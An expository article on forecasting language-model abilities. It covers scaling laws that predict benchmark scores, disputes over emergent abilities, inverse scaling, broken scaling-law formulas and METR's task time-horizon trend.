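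Predicting benchmark scores required data from larger models than predicting loss did. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7 per cent by fitting only models with up to 411 million parameters. Their score fit also included a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Without it, the error in the best forecast rose from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent.

In 2024, Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. According to Meta's technical report, the loss step extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude in compute, but the score step similarly drew on both the small runs and the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute. The forecast was slightly too low. It covered only one benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

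In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two larger models on eight benchmarks separately. The larger models had 7 and 13 billion parameters and used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small run. Both forecasts were within 2 points on four of the benchmarks, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points.

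The errors varied widely between benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the predicted task loss for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.7 per cent, but the predicted score was off by only 4.2 per cent. On ARC Challenge, a 7 per cent error in loss led to a 16.9 per cent error in the score. Using loss on general web text instead of task loss cut the score error to 1.4 per cent. But Bhagia and colleagues found this from the target models' results, and the same change made the forecasts for some other benchmarks worse.

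One possible warning sign that a developer could check beforehand is how much a benchmark's task loss fluctuates at the end of a small model's training. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the score step, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten benchmarks. That figure depends heavily on Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

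### Skipping the loss step

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict the score directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and C is the training compute. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α is 0.2, for example, three successive tenfold increases in compute raise a score of 5 per cent to 15, then 30, then 47 per cent.

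Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks separately, at up to 6.7 times the largest compute in the fit. The average error was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. On the same models, two-step forecasts, which predict loss from compute and then the score from loss, had about three times the error of direct forecasts, although some two-step curves had fitted the smaller models better. The researchers attribute this to errors in the predicted loss that grow when it is converted to a score.

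Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors averaging more than 30 points when they skipped the loss step. The two tests differed in ways that probably matter. Krajewski's team extrapolated a much shorter distance, kept to 20 tokens per parameter and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Bhagia's targets had about 380 and 570 tokens per parameter, while the small models in the fit had at most 200. A direct formula seems to work when the small models already score well above chance and the target follows the same recipe. Neither test shows that it would work when extrapolating by a factor of 100.

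| Forecast | Target | Extrapolation distance in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | average of 17 tasks | 24 | 0.05 to 2.9 per cent of the error rate |
| Llama 3 | one benchmark | about 10,000 in the loss step | slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues | eight benchmarks, separately | 80 and 200 | about 4 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, separately | up to 6.7 | 2 points on average |

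### Tasks that do not follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre's study separately, using the same models. On 18 tasks (39 per cent), the score closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend, scattered widely or jumped suddenly.

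Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse a comparison. Models trained on the RedPajama dataset appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on the C4 dataset when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with those of another team, which had used some of the same training text and tasks. Three of the ten shared tasks showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but rose steadily in data from the other team, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, the other team's data showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

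These results conflict with the successful forecasts less than the papers' titles suggest. Gadre used only the 17 tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model had scored at least 10 points above chance, whereas Lourie's 46 included many that the small models could hardly do. Averaging also partly cancels out the peculiarities of different tasks, and Gadre's forecasts for single tasks were much worse than for the average. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, the forecast error rate was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training text.

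The 39 per cent success rate applies only to straight-line fits on models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Tasks with a sudden jump count as failures, though a sigmoid might fit them. A task with no trend among these models could still show one among larger models.

Gadre's result on HellaSwag is harder to explain, because Bhagia's team forecast that benchmark within 2 points and Krajewski's within 3. The difference must come from the methods. Gadre's team used loss on general web text and an exponential curve, while Bhagia's used task loss and a sigmoid, fitted to about 1,400 snapshots taken during training. Nobody has tested which of these choices mattered. A developer therefore can't take a benchmark's predictability in someone else's study as evidence that it will be predictable in a new one.

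### The probability of wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why loss can improve smoothly while multiple-choice scores do not. Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the right answer, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of every wrong option.

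Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong answers, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, the model is wrong, but its loss is the same. A larger model can even have a lower loss than a smaller one and a worse score. Real probabilities are usually much smaller than these, because most of the text a model might produce is not on the list of choices.

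| | Right answer | Wrong answers | Loss on the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.004 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 5.5 nats | right |
| Larger model | 0.020 | 0.030, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.9 nats | wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families. On about 90 per cent of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the choices, the share of questions above that threshold fell to 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

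They argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, and they are right in that the average loss does not determine the average score. But the score can still be a smooth function of loss if the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together in a regular way. This must happen fairly often, because Bhagia's sigmoids fitted the scores of their small models with average errors of 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. The probabilities of wrong answers are better treated as a hidden variable, which can start to matter when the training text changes.

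Adding this variable to the forecast isn't simple. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes wrong answers into account, which improved the forecasts for some benchmarks. But for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3 to 18.3 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but did not show that such trends can be extrapolated. Their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write its answer, exact-match scoring causes other difficulties.

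### Giving small models hints

On a hard benchmark, every affordable small model may score near zero. For example, Marin's Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations all scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent on GSM8K, so Marin's William Held used models from other developers to fit the step that predicts scores.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use the small models after all. They made each problem easier by a measured amount, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, H, and the team fitted one sigmoid to

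β₁·log₁₀ C + β₂·H + β₃

with constants for the floor and ceiling. An increase of one unit in H then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). If β₂/β₁ is 2, for instance, one unit of help is worth a hundredfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the true score, 25.9 per cent, of a model trained with 10²³, or 1,000 times as much compute. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a score 13 points too low. Its forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the compute of the model being predicted.

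The exchange rate between help and compute has only been observed, whereas established physics justifies cooling a wind tunnel. The forecast also assumes that the rate stays the same up to the target scale. The most accurate version blended each small model's predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution, and a developer training the most capable model in the world might not have a suitable teacher. The forecast was also sensitive to noise. With one training run at most sizes instead of three, the average error over nine fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

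The simpler versions, which only show part of the solution, need no teacher. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the forecasts from two of these versions, and the average beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one of these comparisons, the ordinary sigmoid was fitted to only two small models and predicted a score near 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent. All these tests used models whose scores were already available.

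### Regressions across public models

Most researchers can't train a series of models, but they can download other people's. The difficulty is that developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by using benchmark scores in place of compute:

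1. Collect the scores of many public models on standard benchmarks. Ruan's team used 77 models from 21 families.
2. Combine the scores into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. Three numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and one alone captured nearly 80 per cent.
3. Fit the score on the benchmark of interest as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of those numbers.
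4. Calculate the same numbers for a stronger model and read off its forecast score.

Within a model family, the most important of these numbers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The line differed between families, so compute alone predicted scores poorly across developers.

The team fitted its curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then tested the curves on 30 larger models. It published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since, including one with 405 billion parameters that had used about 450 times the largest compute in the main fit. The forecasts held up well on the four tasks the team highlights, which earlier researchers had called unpredictable.

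The method is less useful for forecasting a model that does not exist yet, because it needs that model's scores on standard benchmarks. It mostly predicts some abilities from others. To forecast before training, a developer must first extrapolate the trend in its own model family, often from only three to five models. The fitted weights suggest that programming skill matters most for acting as an agent, but they don't show that more training on code would produce better agents, because scores on standard benchmarks rise together, much as current and radius do in tokamaks.

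Later work gives less support for sharing one curve between developers. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids from loss to score on one collection of models and applied them to models from two other families. Even with the true loss as input, the errors were about four times as large as on new runs from the original collection. This is evidence against fitting the step from loss to score on outside models, as Held had to do for Delphi, but it doesn't test Ruan's method, which doesn't use loss.

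### Learned predictors

Hu and colleagues then dropped the formula and trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast scores. They used data from 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, NeuNeu predicts the scores for the rest from the scores so far and the model's losses on individual tokens, not just their average. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to each task.

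The sigmoids had the advantage of using the true future loss, but they did not use the new run's scores so far. Those scores account for most of NeuNeu's lead. A version of NeuNeu given only the early scores, and no losses, achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement.

NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 per cent ranges contained 77.6 per cent of the true scores, close to the intended share. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the sigmoids. A developer could use it to stop a disappointing run early. But the longest forecast covers only a fivefold increase in training on a model that is already being trained, so NeuNeu can't help a developer decide whether to start a run ten or a hundred times larger than any before.

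## Emergent abilities: sudden jumps, measurement effects and reversals

Benchmark scores are hardest to forecast when all the available models are close to chance. On some tasks, language models stayed near chance while training compute grew by several powers of ten, then improved sharply within one or two model sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that such an ability could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores alone.

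"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers among its examples. GPT-3 scored close to zero on them until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA until about 10²³. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10²² operations but much better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

Experts misjudged what scaling could achieve on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using five times as much compute.

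Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and can be lowered by, for example, better training text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many emergent abilities come from scores of this kind. The next table shows the effect when each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token.

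| Size | Loss per token (nats) | Tokens right, per cent | All ten right, per cent | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90 | 37 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95 | 61 | 0.5 |

On a test of 50 questions, the two smallest models would probably score zero or close to it, and the ability would seem to appear at size 100. But the score follows exactly from the loss, as e^(−10 × loss), the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. In this example, a forecaster who measured the loss could therefore have predicted the jump.

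Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of exactly correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also created jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

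Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be stronger evidence if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those metrics, which are probably among the most common. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not ruled out genuine emergence.

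Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with exact-match scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved while the score stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

### Is the smoother score the right one?

The all-or-nothing score may be what matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a policymaker wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task, not how many steps it gets right. A smoother score can also give credit for the wrong thing. If the task is to add 6,512 and 2,377, which makes 8,889, a score that counts correct digits rates the answers 8,888 and 1,889 equally, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

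A smooth metric also helps a forecaster only if someone chose it before the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, so a few should show a jump by chance. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tries 40 metrics after a jump will probably find one that makes it look gradual.

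Some jumps remain under a different metric. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and arithmetic word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

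Du and colleagues then rescored the two multiple-choice exams with a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA also persisted with a score based on probability.

This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, another continuous metric. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25 per cent scores 0.75, while a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5. The score can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 as the model becomes less overconfident, even if it learns nothing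 about the answers. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but only within the range that guessing could explain. Some of LaMDA's smooth curves may also fall within that range.

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it, because losses on different text are not comparable. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold can forecast when the next model with the same recipe will reach it, but can't use this method to find a threshold that no model has crossed.

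*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage explanation. The result shows that a real threshold can exist, but the task is artificial, and nobody knows how many layers a network needs for most useful abilities. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

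### Luck and hidden progress

Even two networks of the same size can differ in whether they have an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines small networks that learned addition from different random seeds, which set details such as the initial weights. When the networks were tested on sums of new lengths, their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused this, the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained.

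Suppose that 10 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size, 50 per cent at ten times that size and 90 per cent at a hundred times. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size will usually see a jump, which is as likely to come at the second size as at the third. The forecast for a single large run should therefore be a probability of success. The evidence for such variation between runs comes from small networks, and a developer can't afford to repeat a frontier run many times to check it.

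*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) together with memory and knowledge of language. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning itself improved sharply during a short period early in training, just as the networks formed circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it.

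A network can also make progress while its performance curve stays flat. In a task called sparse parity, a network has to learn which few bits in a long string determine the answer. Its loss and error show no improvement for the first few hundred training steps, but Barak and colleagues found that the network was gradually approaching the solution during those steps. An internal measurement could therefore give early warning of an improvement before the loss falls, but the researchers already knew what solution to look for.

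### Attempts to see a jump coming

The most direct approach is to measure tiny success rates accurately. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps attempting a problem until it passes. An ordinary test will almost certainly record zero for a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in a million. The researchers used the trend in these success rates to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code before they trained it, and the prediction was very close.

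This method needs more attempts as the success rate falls. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent takes about 100 successes, and so about 10 million attempts. Even with this method, the researchers found that improvement on some tasks accelerated with scale in a way that a standard scaling law could not fit.

Snell and colleagues brought the jump forward instead. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, allows weaker models to succeed at it. Their method has four steps:

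1. Take snapshots of a small model at several stages of training, all too weak to beat chance with ordinary prompting.
2. Fine-tune each snapshot on several amounts of data. The most useful amounts are often only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit the score as a flat line that starts to rise when the pretraining loss falls below a threshold L*. Fit the threshold itself as L* = c + k·(log D)^m, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and c, k and m are constants.
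4. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, Snell and colleagues predicted, to within 0.1 nats, the threshold at which the ability appeared. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

An error of 0.1 nats is large compared with that lead. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes about 2.3 times the compute for a model with a billion parameters and about nine times for one with 10 billion, according to the refitted Chinchilla constants. Those constants come from other models and other text, so these figures are rough. Snell and colleagues also give a probability distribution for the threshold, which is more useful than a single number when the forecast is this uncertain.

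Van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated much further, to 1,000 times the compute, by giving hints to small models. But they used benchmarks that existing models could already do, as did Snell and colleagues in their four main tests. All these methods also require someone to name the ability in advance and write a test for it.

### Trends that reverse

Larger models can also do worse at a task than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022 to find such tasks, had 11 winners. In one winning task, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending.

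Google researchers later ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance on six of the tasks fell at first but rose again in the largest models, and only four kept getting worse. A forecaster who extended the falling trend on those six tasks would have been wrong about the direction of change when extrapolating to only about five times the compute. The researchers suggested that medium-sized models had become good enough to be distracted by the familiar ending, or something like it, and that larger ones could ignore it.

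Loss can reverse too. In an effect called double descent, the error of a translation network falls as the network gets wider, then rises, then falls again, which a formula that can only decrease with size cannot describe.

### Can a formula predict a break?

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, proposes a formula that can bend. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

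where y is the error, x the scale and a the floor. Well below the scale d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the error above the floor follows a power law with exponent −c₀. Well above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative and larger in size than c₀, the error rises after the break, so the formula can describe reversals. Each further break adds another bracket.

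Before the break, the only sign of it in the data is the small difference between the bracket and 1. The next table gives the resulting drop below the original power law when c₁ = 1.

| f | Drop at one tenth of the break's scale | Drop at half the break's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual) | 9 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 0.25 (sharper) | 0.0025 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

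If the measurements scatter by 5 per cent, a forecaster has some chance of detecting the most gradual of the three breaks with data that reach only a tenth of the way to it. The sharpest would be hard to detect even with data that reach halfway.

Experiments by Caballero's team support this. They trained a tiny network on four-digit addition, with 144 to 1,008 training examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. The curve broke sharply at about 415 examples, but they needed results from runs with at least 720 to extrapolate the rest of it accurately. The extrapolation therefore reached at most 1.4 times the largest size used for fitting. Even with noise-free simulated data, they needed points up to about 415. They write that there is currently no way to extrapolate past another sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the data.

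The formula is still useful when the fitted data include the breaks. In a standard comparison with four simpler formulas, it gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69 per cent of the vision tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks. In one test, its predictions held at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. Its accuracy depends on whether a sharp break lies between the data and the target, which is why it could succeed here and still fail on addition.

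Its extra flexibility does not always help, though. Hu and colleagues compared the broken law with ordinary sigmoids on ten benchmarks. Its average error was smaller on four and larger on six, and both did badly on new model families.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and eight of nine language tasks, although many of the competing formulas were simplified versions of it. With two inputs, a break is a line across the plot instead of a single point. A developer might therefore be able to cross that line with little compute, for example by training a small network for longer, and then work out where a large network will meet it.

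Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of the new formula on sparse parity, a task on which the network makes no visible progress at first. The formula still extrapolated accurately. But simulations without noise again led them to conclude that accurate extrapolation requires some of the fitted points to lie close enough to each break.

Forecasters can also state their uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give a single forecast, and that the simplest power laws can't describe a curve that stays flat before it starts to fall. A Bayesian method can give some probability to a break beyond the data. But if the data contain no trace of the break, that probability comes entirely from assumptions about what such curves usually look like.

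Laminar flow in a pipe is the closest engineering parallel, since its friction gives no sign of the coming turbulence. Reynolds's proposal to start with highly disturbed water also resembles fine-tuning, because both deliberately push a system to find out when a different behaviour becomes possible. However, the threshold for lasting turbulence applies to any ordinary fluid in a long, straight, round pipe, while the threshold for an AI ability depends on the training text, the network and the training method. A fine-tuned model has also learned something from its examples that the original model lacks. Finally, engineers know to look for turbulence, but nobody has a complete list of the abilities a larger model might gain.

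### Is the claim that abilities will emerge testable?

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often combine. The weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law in compute, which an experiment could refute by showing that the loss stops falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute the strong hypothesis as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can always say that one will appear in a still larger model.

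Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the general claim, but more specific versions can be proved wrong. Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which a model will start to beat chance on a named benchmark, and a model that reached that loss without beating chance would prove the forecast wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting. That seems too harsh since, as they acknowledge, developers use it to decide how large a model to train.

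Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a jump in a score may not mean that the model has gained the ability the test is named after. Psychologists trust a test of human intelligence partly because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure the same thing. Researchers have much less reason to believe this of tests given to language models.

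Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several kinds of metric and registering predictions before an experiment. Marin published its forecasts of training loss in advance. A comparable forecast of an emergent ability would have to name the task, the metric and the scale at which the score should rise above chance, before anyone trains a model that large.

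## Task time horizons: extrapolating a trend over calendar time

The best-known forecasts of AI agents' abilities give a date rather than a scale. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete and plots it against the models' release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

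### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. It is not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

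1. Pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable timings, use an expert's estimate.
2. Run the AI agent on the same tasks, six times each. A program scores the attempts, and staff check for cheating.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of task length.
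4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t the human time. The constant α measures the model's ability, and β how fast success falls with each doubling of length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose that α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. The horizon is then 2⁷, or 128 minutes.

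| Task length for a human expert | Chance of success, per cent |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97 |
| 16 minutes | 86 |
| 64 minutes | 65 |
| 128 minutes | 50 |
| 8.5 hours | 23 |
| 34 hours | 8 |

The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of only 26 minutes.

The 50 per cent chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

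### The date as a stand-in

Nguyen and Fithian point out that this calculation doesn't use the release date. METR uses the date only to plot the results. The plot's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means exponential growth over time.

But the date only stands in for the things that improve a model, such as training compute, algorithms, data, reinforcement learning and the spending that pays for them. These have all risen together, like current and radius in tokamaks, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. If the horizon is proportional to compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every six months. If spending then slows and compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes twelve months to double, and this change could not have been predicted from the earlier points.

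Forecasters would do better to plot horizons against compute, but they lack the data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public records for 62 AI systems and found both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon for only seven. Developers had disclosed too little to estimate compute for any of the closed 2026 models in his sample. Someone forecasting a year ahead therefore doesn't know how far they are extrapolating in the quantities that matter, such as compute.

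### What the trend predicted

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. Every row of this table except the last comes from that release.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
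| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of 3 to 4 hours a year later. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the estimate's interval was above the forecast.

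Growth had sped up, but the new tasks accounted for some of the apparent speed-up. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raising GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

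Costa compared the two suites using seven models tested on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the 165-day doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the new figure, so the change of suite accounts for most of the difference between the two doubling times. The change doesn't explain why growth on the old suite has also been faster since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days compared with a long-run average of 196.

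The starting year matters even more. The next table shows Opus 4.5's horizon extrapolated by one year, to November 2026, using METR's doubling times from the January release.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after only a year, although all three start from the same model.

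On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

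### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). When a model starts to solve those, few failures are left to set an upper limit on its horizon, so the interval around the estimate widens. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores instead bunch together near the maximum.

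Little information remains, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose β is 0.6 and the suite has 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 12 hours should pass 13 or 14 of them, and one with a horizon of 24 hours about 18. Chance typically moves the count by nearly three, so a doubling of the horizon is hard to distinguish from luck. Running each task more times helps little, because an agent tends to get the same result every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all passed or all failed in 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

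Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, as he remembered it, to 8 or 20 hours.

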